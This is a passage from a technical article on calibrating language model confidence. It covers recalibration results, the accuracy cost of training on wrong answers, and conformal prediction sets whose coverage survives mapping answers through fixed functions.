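For two smaller models that were already well calibrated, the regression made almost no difference. For a third, which had seen the labelled questions in earlier training, it lowered the AUROC from 0.883 to 0.873. A model's answers to questions it has seen are a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, so the examples used for recalibration should be new to the model.

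The training can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, Llama answered 53% of questions correctly after training, compared with 61% when simply asked for an answer and a confidence. Wrong answers in the training data teach the model what low confidence looks like, but they also teach it to give wrong answers. In one of the smaller models, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%.

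### Prediction sets

A user who doesn't need a probability for each answer can ask for a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Unlike most kinds of calibration, this property survives every fixed function. Let S be the set, Y the true answer and f(S) the set obtained by applying f to every member of S. Whenever Y is in S, f(Y) is in f(S), so

Pr(f(Y) ∈ f(S)) ≥ Pr(Y ∈ S) ≥ 90%.

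The proof doesn't assume calibration, and it still works if f depends on the question, as long as the same function is applied to the true answer. Coverage also survives going from processed answers back to the original ones. If a set of years contains the true year 90% of the time, the set of all dates in those years contains the true date 90% of the time.

Conformal prediction is a common way to build such sets. It scores the true answer to each of, say, 100 labelled questions as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The 91st smallest score becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new question includes every answer whose score is no higher. If the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model's probabilities are. Dixon used a related method to draw a region around each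 estimated forecast. The 90% regions contained the correct forecast in 94 of 100 new cases for one model and 90 of 100 for the other.

The drawback of this robustness is that the sets can be larger than necessary. Suppose the set {1912, 1913, 1921} contains the true year 90% of the time. Converting it to decades gives {1910s, 1920s}, which is also correct when the true year is 1915 or 1928. The new set may contain the true decade 98% of the time, even though "1910s" alone would have been enough for 90%. Building a new set from the merged probabilities avoids this but requires answers labelled by decade.

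For free text, building the set after normalising is usually the only practical option, because a set of strings would have to include the exact wording of the reference answer. Poor probabilities don't break the guarantee, but they can make the sets too large to be useful.

A set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Its coverage, like calibration, can be right on average but too low for a particular subject.
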